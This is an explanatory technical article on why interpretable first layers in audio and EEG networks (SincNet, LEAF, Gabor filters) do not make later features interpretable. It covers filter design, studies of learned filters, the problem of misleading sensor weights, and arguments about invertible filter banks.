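# Why a readable input layer does not make a neural network's later features interpretable

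## What can be read off a constrained input layer?

A constrained input layer is the first layer of a neural network, with its filters restricted to a form people can read, where each filter passes one band of frequencies or belongs to one sensor. Engineers put such layers at the front of networks that recognise speakers, classify household sounds, detect faked speech or decode brain recordings. A common motive is interpretability, the hope of learning from the network itself how it reaches its answers. The best-known design is SincNet, which Ravanelli and Bengio (2018) proposed in *Speaker Recognition from Raw Waveform with SincNet* for telling speakers apart by their voices. Researchers have since applied it to many other signals. The layer does make part of the network readable, but researchers often draw conclusions too quickly about how much of the network becomes readable with it.

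### Filters and the layers after them

A microphone or an electrode delivers a signal as a list of numbers, often thousands per second. A convolutional layer processes this list with filters. A filter is a short list of weights, h[0] to h[L−1], that slides along the signal x. At each time point n the layer multiplies the nearby samples by the weights and adds up the products:

y[n] = h[0]·x[n] + h[1]·x[n−1] + … + h[L−1]·x[n−L+1]

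The output y is also a signal over time, called the filter's feature map. A layer with 80 filters turns one recording into 80 feature maps.

Every filter strengthens some frequencies and weakens others. The filter (½, ½) averages neighbouring samples, so a slowly changing signal passes almost unchanged, while a signal that flips between +1 and −1 at every sample disappears. The filter (½, −½) does the reverse. A filter's frequency response is how strongly it passes each frequency, and anyone can compute it from the weights. This is true of every first-layer filter, constrained or not, because the filter works directly on the recording.

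The network then applies a nonlinearity, a fixed function such as setting negative values to zero, and usually pools the result, summarising neighbouring time points by their mean or maximum. The second convolutional layer takes the feature maps as input instead of the recording. An ordinary filter in this layer has separate weights for every map and adds up the results. More layers follow, and the last produces a probability for each possible answer, such as each speaker. Training adjusts the weights of all layers together, in small steps that reduce errors on labelled examples. A hidden feature is whatever a unit beyond the first layer comes to respond to.

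### The sinc layer

Ravanelli and Bengio argued that when every weight in the first layer is learned, the filters often have ragged frequency responses or pass several unrelated bands at once, especially when training data are scarce. They therefore fixed the filter's shape and trained only its place on the frequency axis.

The shape is that of a band-pass filter, which passes everything between a lower cutoff f₁ and an upper cutoff f₂ and blocks the rest. Two low-pass filters are enough to build it. One passes all frequencies below f₂, the other all frequencies below f₁, and their difference passes only what lies between the cutoffs. The ideal low-pass filter has a rectangle as its frequency response. The inverse Fourier transform, which converts a frequency response back into weights, turns a rectangle with cutoff f into the weights 2f·sinc(2πfn), where sinc(x) = sin(x)/x and sinc(0) =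 1. The band-pass filter is therefore

g[n] = 2f₂ sinc(2πf₂n) − 2f₁ sinc(2πf₁n)

Here n counts samples from the centre of the filter, and the cutoffs are fractions of the sampling rate. For a band from 500 to 1,000 Hz in a recording with 16,000 samples per second, f₁ is 0.03125 and f₂ is 0.0625. The weight at the centre is 2(f₂ − f₁) = 0.0625, the weight eight samples away is about −0.040, and all the others also follow from f₁ and f₂.

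For 80 filters of length 100, an ordinary layer learns 8,000 weights, while a sinc layer learns only 160 cutoffs. Doubling the filter length raises the number of weights to 16,000 but leaves the number of cutoffs unchanged. Ravanelli and Bengio left the gain of each filter to the later layers, which can give its output more or less importance. A reader can therefore learn from the cutoffs which frequencies a filter passes, but not how much the network relies on its output.

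The formula also describes an infinitely long filter. A real filter has to be cut short, which makes the response ripple inside the band and lets through some energy from outside it. SincNet reduces this leakage with a Hamming window, a curve that fades the weights towards both ends of the filter, but the window also blurs the edges of the band. As a rule of thumb, a single filter with this window cannot pass a band narrower than about 1.3 times the sampling rate divided by the number of weights in the filter, measured at half power. For the 251-weight filters in SincNet's experiments, the narrowest possible band at 16,000 samples per second is about 80 Hz wide, however close together the two cutoffs are.

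Sometimes a filter's label is wrong. Jeon, Cho and Suh (2026), in *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models*, examined a sinc layer in their own network for EEG, the recording of brain activity through electrodes on the scalp. The cutoffs of its 64 filters covered 2 to 100 Hz, but the code divided by the sampling rate twice, once in the cutoffs and once in the time index, so every filter passed only frequencies below about 0.73 Hz. The filter labelled 38–42 Hz amplified a 0.3 Hz wave by a factor of about 160 and let almost nothing through at 40 Hz. The range from 8 to 30 Hz, where imagined movements mainly show up, held 14% of the signal's power before the layer and 0.58% after it.

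The fault was not apparent from the network's performance. In the development log of Jeon and colleagues, a simple classifier on the network's features scored 0.715 with the faulty layer and 0.538 with the ordinary convolution it replaced. Even reading the bands, the most modest use of a sinc layer, requires measuring the response of the filters as they actually run.

### Gabor filters and one filter per sensor

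Other shapes serve the same purpose. Zeghidour, Teboul and colleagues (2021), in *LEAF*, used Gabor filters, in which a wave swells and fades under a bell curve:

φ(t) = e^(i2πηt) · e^(−t²/2σ²) / (√(2π)·σ)

Training sets the centre frequency η and the duration σ. The frequency response is itself a bell curve around η, and longer filters have narrower curves. LEAF then squares the magnitude of the output, which turns each feature map into the energy of its band over time. It smooths and downsamples each map with its own averaging filter, then compresses loud passages with settings learned for each band. No step combines bands, so each output map still represents a single band.

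LEAF averaged 76.9% accuracy over eight sound-classification tasks, compared with 73.9% for fixed filters on a scale modelled on human hearing and 73.1% for SincNet. SincNet was better than LEAF at identifying speakers, with 43.5% accuracy against 33.1%. A LEAF front end with 64 filters has 448 parameters, while the networks Zeghidour and colleagues put behind it had 4 million and 81 million. Training hardly moved LEAF's filters from their starting positions, as Zhang, Wickramasinghe and colleagues (2025) also point out in *Should Audio Front-ends be Adaptive?*.

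When there are several sensors, a layer can keep the sensors separate as well as the frequency bands. The EEG network in *Design and Decoding of a Novel Steering Motor Imagery Paradigm* applies its sinc filters to each electrode's recording separately. With 20 filters and 30 electrodes, such a layer would produce 600 feature maps, each labeled with a band and a place on the scalp. The network then applies a spatial convolution, which forms weighted sums over all the electrodes, so features after the first layer can no longer be labeled with a single place.

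### What SincNet's authors found

A second paper, *Interpretable Convolutional Filters with SincNet* (Ravanelli and Bengio, 2018), compared SincNet with an ordinary convolutional network that differed only in the first layer. The speaker-recognition experiments used 12 to 15 seconds of training speech per person and test sentences lasting 2 to 6 seconds. TIMIT and LibriSpeech contain read speech, while DIRHA contains speech from a distant microphone in a home.

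| Task | SincNet, error (%) | Ordinary network, error (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying a speaker, TIMIT (462 speakers) | 0.85 | 1.65 |
| Identifying a speaker, LibriSpeech (2,484 speakers) | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| Verifying a claimed identity, LibriSpeech | 0.51 | 0.58 |
| Recognising speech, TIMIT | 17.2 | 18.1 |
| Recognising speech, DIRHA | 37.2 | 40.0 |

The gap on LibriSpeech identification is tiny. The speech-recognition gaps are more reliable because they are averages over five training runs, with a standard deviation of at most 0.2 points. On these tasks, the constraint made the filters readable without reducing accuracy and sometimes improved it.

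After training the layer to identify speakers, Ravanelli and Bengio added up the frequency responses of all its filters. The sum had three peaks. The first was in the range of voice pitch, which averages 133 Hz in men and 234 Hz in women. The second was near 500 Hz, the average frequency of the first formant (a resonance of the vocal tract) in English vowels. The third ran from 900 to 1,400 Hz, where some important second formants lie. The ordinary network also concentrated on low frequencies, but without clear peaks at the formants.

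The match with phonetics is suggestive, but the researchers made it afterwards, by eye, on a single task. Later layers determine how much each sinc filter matters, but the sum counts all the filters equally, so a peak shows only where they cluster.

Their other experiment is stronger because they knew the right answer beforehand. They added heavy noise between 2.0 and 2.5 kHz to the TIMIT recordings and trained both networks to recognise speech. After one hour of speech, SincNet's summed response already had a visible dip in the noisy band, while the ordinary network had only given more weight to low frequencies. By the end of training, both had a hole at 2.0–2.5 kHz. So the filters do respond to the task, and sinc filters respond sooner. But the hole was just as visible in the ordinary filters when their response was plotted, so the constraint was not what made the pattern readable.

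All of this concerns only the first convolutional layer. Ravanelli and Bengio argue for interpretability when discussing that layer's feature maps, which they fairly call "definitely more interpretable and human-readable" because the filter bank depends only on parameters with a clear physical meaning. In the same paper's abstract, they make a broader claim, calling the proposed architecture "more interpretable than standard CNNs". In the abstract of their first paper, they had claimed only that the filters in the first layer would be more meaningful.

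SincNet's 80 filters are followed by two ordinary convolutional layers and three fully connected layers of 2,048 units each, in which every unit takes input from every unit of the layer before. The connections among those three layers alone have more than 8 million weights, while the filters have 160 cutoffs. The ordinary network in the comparison has the same later layers, and the paper does not examine what they compute in either network. The evidence supports the claim that SincNet's first layer is more readable, but not that the architecture is more readable beyond that layer.

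### What recent papers claim for the layer

*SincDPNet* (Chowdhury, Samui and Saha, 2026) describes a small network that recognises seven classes of bathroom sound, intended for monitoring older people at home without cameras. Its compact version has 25 sinc filters, whose 50 parameters can be read directly in hertz, as claimed. The remaining 2,798 parameters, 98% of the network, belong to the later layers and the classifier.

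Chowdhury and colleagues state that the network's interpretability "comes directly from its first layer". They use plots of how strongly each filter responds to each class of sound to explain both correct predictions and confusions in physical terms. Some of their results fit that explanation badly. The sound of a basin tap excited a fairly distinct group of filters, so a reader of the plots would expect the network to recognise it, but the compact network recognised only 8.2% of the basin-tap clips and mistook more than half of them for the bathroom tap. It also mistook doors for a walker or crutch in 67.7% of cases and made the opposite mistake in only 1.0%. The researchers themselves conclude that average spectral overlap cannot explain this asymmetry, and they point to the timing of the impacts instead. The plots describe the sounds after filtering but do not show what the rest of the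 network does with them.

*PG-MCTFormer* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents an EEG decoder as "interpretable" in its title. The decoder distinguishes four imagined movements with 85.08% accuracy. Its sinc filters start from three standard brain rhythms: theta (4–8 Hz), mu (8–13 Hz) and beta (13–30 Hz). Training can shift the lower cutoff by at most 2 Hz and the bandwidth by at most another 2 Hz. The paper's interpretability analysis reports that the learned filters remain aligned with the standard bands, but these limits left them little room to do otherwise.

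The bands also match their names only loosely. The mu filters have 33 weights at 250 samples per second, so by the rule of thumb above they cannot be narrower than about 10 Hz, twice the width of the mu band. The filters' output then passes through a stage that combines electrodes, and then through a Transformer, a type of network that relates every time step to every other.

*Frequency Selective Neural Networks as a Foundation Architecture for Time Series Learning* (Huang, Sun and Hu, 2026) uses the strongest wording, describing a whole architecture as "guaranteeing physical interpretability". Each of the architecture's filters has a learned centre frequency and bandwidth, but the same layer also contains weights that mix the signal's channels, and those weights do not represent frequencies.

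Other papers limit their claims to what the layer can support. *Deep Riemannian Networks for end-to-end EEG decoding* calls its sinc layer "readily interpretable as a bandpass filter" and makes no broader claim. *Acoustic neural networks* (2025) describes an interpretable front end of five sinc filters, followed by recurrent layers, which carry information from one time step to the next. A survey of synthetic speech detectors in *Neural Encoding Detection is Not All You Need for Synthetic Speech Detection* (2026) notes a growing imbalance in these systems, which put a simple sinc filter bank in front of an increasingly complex analysis stage.

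### Three claims to keep apart

Much of the confusion comes from one word covering three different claims.

The most modest claim is that the filter parameters are readable, meaning that a person can look at the first layer and state, in hertz or by electrode name, what each filter passes. The formula supports this claim, provided that a measurement confirms it.

A stronger claim is input dependence, meaning that the output of the network, or of a hidden unit, changes when someone alters a given band or sensor. Testing this requires changing the input. *Physics-Aware Machine Learning for Seismic and Volcanic Signal Interpretation* (2026) describes the general method, which is to filter out a band or mask a stretch of time and record how much the network's error rises. *EEG-Xplain* (2026) filters one band out of one electrode's recording and measures the resulting change in the network's confidence.

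Many papers infer dependence from the parameters without testing it by intervention. Mayor-Torres, Ravanelli and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable SincNet-based Deep Learning for Emotion Recognition from EEG brain activity*, write that inspecting the learned filters shows which part of the spectrum the network uses for its predictions. *Deep learning-based electroencephalic decoding of the phase-lagged transcranial alternating current stimulation* makes the same inference for an ordinary first layer, treating its frequency bands as a guide to how much weight the model gives a frequency range. *SUP-MCRL* (2026) makes a similar inference about sensors. Its EEG model has a learned gate for each electrode, and the paper interprets the suppression of nearly half of the electrodes as electrode selection. But a filter or an open gate only makes a band or sensor available to later layers. It doesn't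 show that the network uses that input, because a later layer can multiply a faint feature map by ten or a strong one by zero.

The strongest claim is about what a hidden feature means, which includes both the property of the input it tracks and how the network uses it. Suppose a unit in SincNet's third layer becomes active whenever there is energy at 100–200 Hz and at 900–1,400 Hz at the same time. Both bands are readable in the first layer. Removing either one makes the unit inactive, so it clearly depends on both. But the unit might track a certain vowel in a low voice, one particular speaker, or the hum and hiss of one microphone. Establishing the feature's meaning requires testing the unit on sounds that have one of these properties but not the others, and then finding out what the later layers do with its output.

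## Do the learned filters show what the network uses?

People who draw conclusions about a whole network from its readable filters usually rely on the fact that the filters are trained. Training adjusts the filters to reduce errors, so if many filters end up in one band, the network presumably needs that band. Ravanelli and Bengio recommended inspecting the filters because it "provides insight into what the network is actually learning". Mayor-Torres and colleagues relied on the same idea for EEG.

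If the learned filters show what the network uses, badly placed filters should move during training, filters with different starting positions should end up in similar places, and filters trained for different tasks should differ. Experiments on sound and images show that these predictions often fail.

### Four starting layouts, four filter banks

Anderson, Kinnunen and Harte (2023), in *Learnable Frontends That Do Not Learn*, trained a version of LEAF, the front end with Gabor filters, from four starting layouts of 40 filters each. The mel and Bark layouts follow human pitch perception, with many narrow filters at low frequencies and fewer, wider ones at high frequencies. The linear layout has evenly spaced filters of equal width. For the fourth, the researchers drew the centre frequencies at random to give training a poor start.

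One task was to detect speech in noise, and the other was to identify 397 species of birds. Most of the energy in speech lies between about 300 Hz and 3.4 kHz, while birds sing between about 800 Hz and 8 kHz, so filters that adapt to their task should cover different frequencies for each.

To measure how far a filter had moved, Anderson and colleagues treated its frequency response before and after training as two probability distributions, P and Q, and calculated the Jensen–Shannon distance between them:

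D(P, Q) = √(½·KL(P‖M) + ½·KL(Q‖M)), where M = (P + Q)/2

KL(A‖B) is the sum of A·log₂(A/B) over all frequencies, a standard measure of how much one distribution departs from another. The distance is 0 for identical responses and 1 for responses that do not overlap. Shifting a narrow filter even slightly produces a large distance, so the narrow mel filters at low frequencies can have large distances without moving far in hertz.

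For each layout, the table gives the average distance the filters moved and the results, first with the filters fixed at their starting positions and then with trained filters. The F1 score for speech detection penalises both missed speech and false alarms, and a perfect detector scores 1.

| Starting layout | Speech: distance moved | Speech: F1, fixed / trained | Birds: distance moved | Birds: accuracy (%), fixed / trained |
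|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.07 | 0.841 / 0.862 | 0.43 | 71.6 / 73.4 |
| Mel | 0.13 | 0.826 / 0.858 | 0.22 | 71.4 / 71.8 |
| Bark | 0.10 | 0.834 / 0.860 | 0.30 | 70.8 / 71.6 |
| Random | 0.23 | 0.802 / 0.807 | 0.51 | 68.1 / 71.5 |

After training, the filter banks still looked much like their starting layouts. Only the random bank changed its overall shape, drifting towards the linear layout on the bird task. Yet the four networks identified birds almost equally well, with accuracies between 71.5% and 73.4%. Someone would conclude from the mel bank that birdsong needs the finest resolution at low frequencies, but from the linear bank that it needs the same resolution at all frequencies. These conclusions would mostly reflect the layouts the researchers chose before training.

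The starting layout matters to some extent. On speech detection, the random bank stayed well behind the others, and on birds, training improved it by 3.4 points. Anderson and colleagues therefore blame the training procedure, arguing that all four starting layouts would lead to similar performance if training worked as intended. They reject the explanation that the mel scale is already close to ideal, because the other layouts hardly moved either.

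Meng, Sethu and Ambikairajah (2024), in *What is Learnt by the LEArnable Front-end (LEAF)?*, also found that the filters' centre frequencies and bandwidths did not change appreciably from their mel starting values on three speech tasks. Only LEAF's compression stage visibly changed. A network with a completely untrained front end recognised 94.78% of spoken keywords, compared with 95.18% for a fully trained one. In one exception, training the filters without the compression stage raised accuracy at identifying languages from 91.73% to 95.13%, while training both together gave 91.03%.

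*EfficientLEAF* (Schlüter and Gutenbrunner, 2022) tried a higher learning rate for the front end to make the filters learn faster. Some of the front end's settings then settled on new values, but accuracy fell. The paper also compared trained Gabor filters with fixed mel filters on six tasks, using the same kind of compression for both. The trained filters were better on four tasks, by 0.2 to 2.1 points, and worse on two, by 0.8 and 1.7 points.

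### Filters that follow the input

In other networks, training changes the filters a lot and always with the same result, but the task is not the reason. Chowers and Weiss (2022), in *What do CNNs Learn in the First Layer and Why?*, studied image networks with ordinary, unconstrained filters. These filters respond to spatial frequency, which is how finely brightness and colour vary across a picture.

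Chowers and Weiss cut the training images into patches the size of a filter and calculated the patches' principal components u₁, u₂ and so on, the patterns along which the patches vary most. In photographs each component corresponds roughly to one spatial frequency. The strength of a bank of K filters w₁, …, w_K at component i is then

e_i² = (1/K) · Σ_k (w_k · u_i)²

The values e₁, e₂, … form the bank's energy profile, which serves much the same purpose as the summed frequency response of SincNet.

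Networks with different random starting weights ended up with almost identical profiles, correlated at 0.97 to 0.99. These profiles peaked at intermediate frequencies and did not resemble the profiles before training. One possible explanation is that intermediate frequencies are the useful ones for recognising objects, since very fine detail is often noise and very coarse variation often comes from lighting.

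Two experiments contradict that conclusion. In the first, Chowers and Weiss froze the first layer at its random starting values, which are about equally strong at all frequencies, and trained only the later layers. Deep networks classified small photographs practically as well as with a trained first layer, because the later layers learned different weights to compensate. Only shallower networks showed a clear difference. In the second, they gave every image a random label, so the network could only memorise. The profiles still correlated with those from the true labels at 0.90 and 0.91 on two sets of everyday photographs and at 0.96 on a set of faces. Such a profile is therefore not evidence that the network has learned to recognise anything.

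Their explanation starts from a simplified network without nonlinearities. Let λ_i be how strongly the training patches vary along component i, η the step size in training and t the number of steps. If the labels are uncorrelated with the individual components, the profile approaches

e_i ∝ (1 − (1 − ηλ_i²)^t) / λ_i

The labels do not appear in this formula. Each training step changes the filters along component i in proportion to that component's correlation with the labels. Even when the component and the labels are unrelated, a finite training set contains a small chance correlation between them, whose typical size is proportional to λ_i. Training therefore strengthens the filters quickly along components where the input varies a lot, but their strength along those components also levels off sooner and at a lower value.

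For example, with a step size of 0.1, three components with λ = 1, 0.3 and 0.1 have strengths of 0.65, 0.29 and 0.10 after 10 steps, so the filters favour the component that varies most. After 100 steps the strengths are 1.00, 1.98 and 0.95, and the middle component is strongest. With unlimited training they would approach 1, 3.3 and 10, the inverse of λ. This end point is called whitening because it makes all components equally strong in the layer's output. Coarse variation dominates in photographs, so the formula predicts a profile that peaks at intermediate frequencies if training stops partway.

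The formula's profiles correlated at 0.90 to 0.96 with those of real, nonlinear networks, although Chowers and Weiss chose the number of steps that gave the best fit.

They also found a case where the explanation fails. They sorted the images by their energy along a single component, divided them into ten equal groups and used the groups as labels. The correlation between the profiles from true and random labels then dropped to around 0. The filters do reflect the task when classes differ in their energy at particular frequencies.

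This exception matters for sound and brain signals. Photographs of cats and trucks hardly differ in the energy of any one component, but imagined movements change the power of EEG between 8 and 30 Hz, and vowels differ in their formants. The result for images therefore may not hold for SincNet or LEAF. It still shows that a consistent and plausible filter pattern may come from the recordings alone, and that retraining on shuffled labels can test whether it does.

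### When movement is evidence about the task

The best-known evidence that the filters show what the network uses is Ravanelli and Bengio's experiment, in which SincNet learned filters that left a gap at a band with added noise. The noise made the band useless for recognising speech, but it also raised the band's variance, and under the whitening formula, filters end up weak in high-variance bands even when the labels are random. The formula was derived for unconstrained filters, so it may not describe SincNet. Training SincNet on the same noisy recordings with shuffled labels would show whether the gap comes from the band's variance or from its uselessness for recognition.

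In *Low-Level Physiological Implications of End-to-End Learning of Speech Recognition*, Coppieters de Gibson and Garner (2022) found agreement between filters trained from different starting points, which was missing from the LEAF experiments. They trained SincNet to recognise speech sounds, starting from the mel scale and three other scales of human hearing. From each of the other three, the narrow filters ended up closer to the mel scale than to the scale they had started from. Training the filters lowered the error rate from 18.0% to 17.5% with 30 filters. These results are evidence that something in speech recognition favours the mel spacing. The evidence would be stronger if the starting scales had been less alike and had included a random one.

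The comparison also left out the filters that training had made wide. Coppieters de Gibson and Garner suspect that wide filters appear because max-pooling after the first layer destroys the timing information that later layers need to combine narrow bands into a wide one. When they moved the first downsampling step to a later layer, the error rate fell from 17.5% to 16.8%, though some wide filters still appeared. If they are right, a wide filter partly compensates for the timing information lost in pooling, and its width is weak evidence of which frequencies matter.

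The largest gains from learnable front ends come from training without labels. In *Learning neural audio features without supervision*, Yadav and Zeghidour (2022) trained networks to match short clips taken from the same recording. They froze the networks and trained only a simple classifier on top to recognise 35 spoken commands. Accuracy was 61.2% with fixed mel filters and 75.0–76.1% with LEAF, depending on the filters' starting layout. LEAF's filters also moved much further from their starting positions than they did in training with labels.

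Most of the gain depended on learning the compression, so it can't be credited to the new filter positions alone. When Yadav and Zeghidour kept LEAF's compression stage fixed and trained the rest, accuracy was only 57.4–63.6%, compared with 61.6–64.5% for SincNet, which has no such stage. Filters initialized randomly did beat filters initialized on the mel scale in every comparison, by about 1 to 6 points. But with only three runs each and standard deviations of up to 3.6 points, these results are weak evidence about which bands matter.

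The way filters move during training is good evidence about the task if filters from very different starting layouts reach the same bands and filters trained on shuffled labels do not. Freezing the filters at their starting positions and retraining the rest of the network shows whether moving them improved performance. Testing whether the finished network depends on those bands still requires changing the input.

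Recent EEG studies often omit these checks. Borra, Benedetti and Magosso (2025), in *Automatically Revealing Multi-Domain EEG Signatures Related to Motor Imagery*, report that their network's features matched the known correlates of imagined movement in frequency, space and time. The match is reassuring, but filters that merely reflected the input could also be tuned to 8–13 Hz, because that rhythm is prominent in most EEG recordings whatever the task.

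In *Retrieving Filter Spectra in CNN for Explainable Sleep Stage Classification* (December 2025), Goerttler, Wang and colleagues also compared the filters with the data. They averaged the frequency responses of all first-layer filters in two sleep-staging networks, and measured how much the data's spectrum differs between sleep stages relative to its variation within each stage. The two curves were similar below about 12 Hz, and they concluded that the networks mainly use these lower frequencies when they classify by spectral content.

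At higher frequencies, the filters no longer followed the differences between sleep stages, but they still resembled the filters trained on the other dataset. Goerttler and colleagues suggest that they capture wave shapes common to all EEG. A simpler possibility is that the two datasets have similar input statistics, since both contain sleep EEG and went through the same 40 Hz low-pass filter. Training on shuffled labels would again help to decide between these explanations. The match below 12 Hz is also less certain than it looks, because one network's filters resolve only steps of 2 Hz, which leaves about six points to compare. The researchers warn that their correlations may be unreliable for this reason.

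They also infer that the networks prioritise the most informative channels, because the filters match the EEG channels better than the channel that records chin muscles. But both networks apply the same first-layer filters to every channel. The weights that combine the channels are in a later layer, which this method does not examine.

### Why sensor weights mislead even in a linear model

Inspecting the channel weights would not have settled the question. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013) showed in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* that a large weight on a sensor does not necessarily mean the sensor picks up the signal of interest, even in a model with no hidden layers.

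Suppose that sensor 1 records a brain signal s together with a strong disturbance d, such as the heartbeat, and that sensor 2 records only the disturbance:

x₁ = s + d
x₂ = d

Sensor 1 reads x₁ = s + d, where s is the brain signal, and sensor 2 reads x₂ = d. The best way to recover s is to subtract the second reading from the first, so the optimal weights are (1, −1). If s is 2 and d is 50, the sensors read 52 and 50, and the subtraction gives 2. Sensor 2 contains no brain signal, yet its weight is as large in magnitude as sensor 1's.

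The weight on sensor 2 correctly shows that the model depends on that sensor. If the sensor were unplugged and read zero, the output would jump from 2 to 52. Shuffling its readings would also increase the model's errors, and *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) confirms for a similar two-sensor model that the shuffling test assigns importance to the sensor without signal. But it would be a mistake to conclude that the brain signal is present at sensor 2. Haufe and colleagues imagine a surgeon who uses such weights to decide where to cut and removes the wrong tissue.

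A sensor with no signal can even get the largest weight. In another of their examples, two classes differ in their average at sensor 1 (1.5 against −1.5) but not at sensor 2, and the noise in the two sensors is negatively correlated. The optimal linear classifier gives sensor 2 twice the weight of sensor 1. Sensor 1 alone has a correlation of 0.83 with the class and sensor 2 only 0.04, but the weighted sum reaches 0.92 because sensor 2 helps cancel sensor 1's noise.

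The size of the misleading weight depends on how much noise the sensors share, and neighbouring electrodes on the scalp share a great deal. If sensor 2 in the first example also had independent noise e, so that x₂ = d + e, the best weight on it relative to sensor 1 would be −Var(d) / (Var(d) + Var(e)). This weight is −½ when the two variances are equal and approaches zero as the shared noise d shrinks.

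Haufe and colleagues propose a correction. Instead of the weights, they look at how each sensor varies together with the model's output ŝ:

a_j = Cov(x_j, ŝ) / Var(ŝ)

For a model with several outputs, the same correction is A = Σ_x W Σ_ŝ⁻¹, where W contains the weights and Σ_x and Σ_ŝ are the covariance matrices of the sensors and the outputs. In the first example, ŝ equals s, which is independent of d, so sensor 1 has Cov(s + d, s) = Var(s) and sensor 2 has Cov(d, s) = 0. Dividing both by Var(s) turns the weights (1, −1) into the pattern (1, 0), which correctly locates the signal at sensor 1 only. Raw weights give the same location only when the sensors are uncorrelated, which is hardly ever true of brain recordings.

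The correction is now part of standard software. *Spatiotemporal Decoding of Explore-Exploit Decisions in the Human Brain* applies it to a decoder for magnetic recordings of brain activity, because the raw weights also pick out sources that only help cancel noise. *Lifestyle and Transcriptional Signatures Associated with Ethnicity/Race-Related Variations in the Functional Connectome* uses it for connections between brain regions. Haufe and colleagues' argument holds for any features, including frequency bands. A model might subtract the energy in one band from the energy in another only to correct for the recording's loudness. The first band would then get a large weight even though it doesn't distinguish the classes.

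However, the corrected pattern shows where the extracted signal appears in the recordings, not how the model weights each sensor. It would give sensor 2 a value of zero even though the model fails without that sensor.

Nonlinear models make the correction itself harder. Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025), in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, give an example with two independent signals and three sensors:

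x₁ = s₁ + d
x₂ = s₂ − d
x₃ = d

The class is positive when s₁ and s₂ have the same sign and negative otherwise. An ideal classifier calculates (x₁ − x₃)(x₂ + x₃) = s₁s₂ and checks the sign. If all the signals vary symmetrically around zero, this product has zero covariance with each of the three sensors, so the original correction would wrongly indicate that none of them contains any signal.

Gjølbye and colleagues therefore approximate the classifier by a linear model around one input at a time and apply the correction to recordings close to that input. For the product above, the local weights are (s₂, s₁, s₁ − s₂). The third weight is usually not zero, although sensor 3 records only the disturbance. Its corrected value is proportional to s₂ − s₁ + (s₁ − s₂), which is correctly zero.

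The method needs enough recordings near each input to estimate the covariances. Each result also holds only for its own input. Because the model multiplies the signals, sensor 1 has no single weight; its weight is positive when s₂ is positive and negative when s₂ is negative.

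## Why does a readable first layer not limit what later layers compute?

Even if the filters reflected their task perfectly, they would not explain the rest of the network. This is true for a mathematical reason that applies to any network with a constrained input layer, wherever training puts the filters.

### Any function fits behind a layer that loses nothing

Write the network as g(h(x)), where x is the recording, h is the readable first layer and g is everything after it. Suppose that h loses no information, meaning that two different recordings never produce the same feature maps. Then there is an inverse, h⁻¹, that turns the feature maps back into the recording. Now take any function F of the recording, such as the one computed by some completely opaque network, and let g first undo h and then apply F:

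g(h(x)) = F(h⁻¹(h(x))) = F(x)

The same first layer h works for every function F that the whole network might compute, so knowing h perfectly does not rule out any of them.

The filters (½, ½) and (½, −½) make a very small example. The first passes low frequencies and the second passes high ones, so both are readable:

y₁[n] = ½x[n] + ½x[n−1]
y₂[n] = ½x[n] − ½x[n−1]

Adding the two maps gives y₁[n] + y₂[n] = x[n], the original recording. If the second layer does this addition, the later layers can compute anything they could have computed without the filters.

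The same trick works on a network that someone has already trained. A Fourier transform T rewrites a recording as the strengths of its frequencies, and the inverse transform T⁻¹ restores the recording. Both consist of fixed weighted sums, so each can serve as a network layer. Vielhaben, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2023), in *Explainable AI for Time Series via Virtual Inspection Layers*, put this pair in front of an existing network f. The result is f(T⁻¹(T(x))), which equals f(x), so the network needs no retraining. (They use the inserted layer to express relevance scores in terms of frequencies.)

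For a clip of 200 milliseconds at 16,000 samples per second, the units of the new first layer would each respond to one frequency, in steps of 5 Hz. That is much finer than any of SincNet's filters. Yet every prediction and every feature in the original layers would stay the same. Anyone could add such a layer to any network without learning anything about the network, so a readable first layer is not enough to make a network interpretable.

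The argument assumes that the later layers can compute F∘h⁻¹. Undoing a bank of filters is not hard for a network, because the inverse can be another bank of filters whose outputs are summed, which is what a convolutional layer computes. A small g can compute fewer functions than a large one, but that limit comes from its size and would be the same behind an unreadable first layer.

### When a filter bank loses nothing

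Let W_j(f) be the frequency response of filter j. If the layer computes an output at every sample, the only thing that matters is the summed squared response:

S(f) = |W₁(f)|² + |W₂(f)|² + … + |W_K(f)|²

*Aliasing in Convnets* (Haider, Lostanlen and colleagues, 2025) shows that the feature maps determine the recording if S(f) is above zero at every frequency, which means that at least one filter passes each frequency. For the two short filters above, the squared responses are cos²(πf) and sin²(πf), where f is the frequency as a fraction of the sampling rate, and they add up to 1 at every frequency.

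A value of S(f) just above zero is enough to recover a frequency in theory, but not always in practice. If only one filter passes the frequency and weakens it to a hundredth of its strength, recovering it means amplifying it a hundredfold, along with any noise in the feature maps. *Instabilities in Convnets for Raw Audio* (2023) examines this problem for banks of 40 filters with random weights. For recordings of equal energy, the gap between the smallest and largest energy that such a layer can output widens as the filters get longer, up to about a thousand weights.

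Some readable filter banks also lose part of the signal. According to *Frame Theory for Signal Processing in Psychoacoustics* (2016), filter banks modelled on the ear often cover only a limited range, typically 0.1–4 kHz for speech, and most of those used for separating sound sources are only approximately invertible. The trainable auditory filters in *ISAC* (2025) are designed to avoid this problem. Their summed response is nearly constant, and with a suitable penalty during training, the same filters can also turn the feature maps back into sound. A well-designed readable layer may therefore preserve a recording better than a layer of random weights does, and so restrict later layers less.

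**Striding.** Many networks keep only every d-th output, which is known as a stride of d. Some frequencies then become indistinguishable. At 4,000 outputs per second, tones of 1,000 Hz and 3,000 Hz give the same samples. This does no harm if each filter passes only one of the two, but a filter that passes both confuses them. Haider, Lostanlen and colleagues measure the confusion with the aliasing terms

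G_n(f) = (1/d) · Σ_j W_j(f) · W_j(f − n/d)*

where the star marks the complex conjugate and n runs from 0 to d − 1. G₀ is just S(f)/d. The layer loses nothing if G₀ is larger than the sizes of all the other terms together, at every frequency. The two short filters pass this test with a stride of 2, because their aliasing terms cancel. The sum of their outputs gives one sample and the difference gives the sample before it. With a stride of 3 they produce only two numbers for every three samples, so they must lose something.

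ReLU discards information by setting negative values to zero, but a layer with enough filters can make up for the loss. If a layer contains both a filter with output y and its negative, later layers can recover y by computing ReLU(y) − ReLU(−y). Puthawala, Kothari and colleagues prove in *Globally Injective ReLU Networks* (2020) that a ReLU layer needs at least twice as many outputs as inputs to preserve all the information in its input, and that a layer with exactly twice as many must consist of such pairs, up to scaling. With random Gaussian weights, large layers need at least 3.4 times as many outputs as inputs, and 10.5 times as many are enough.

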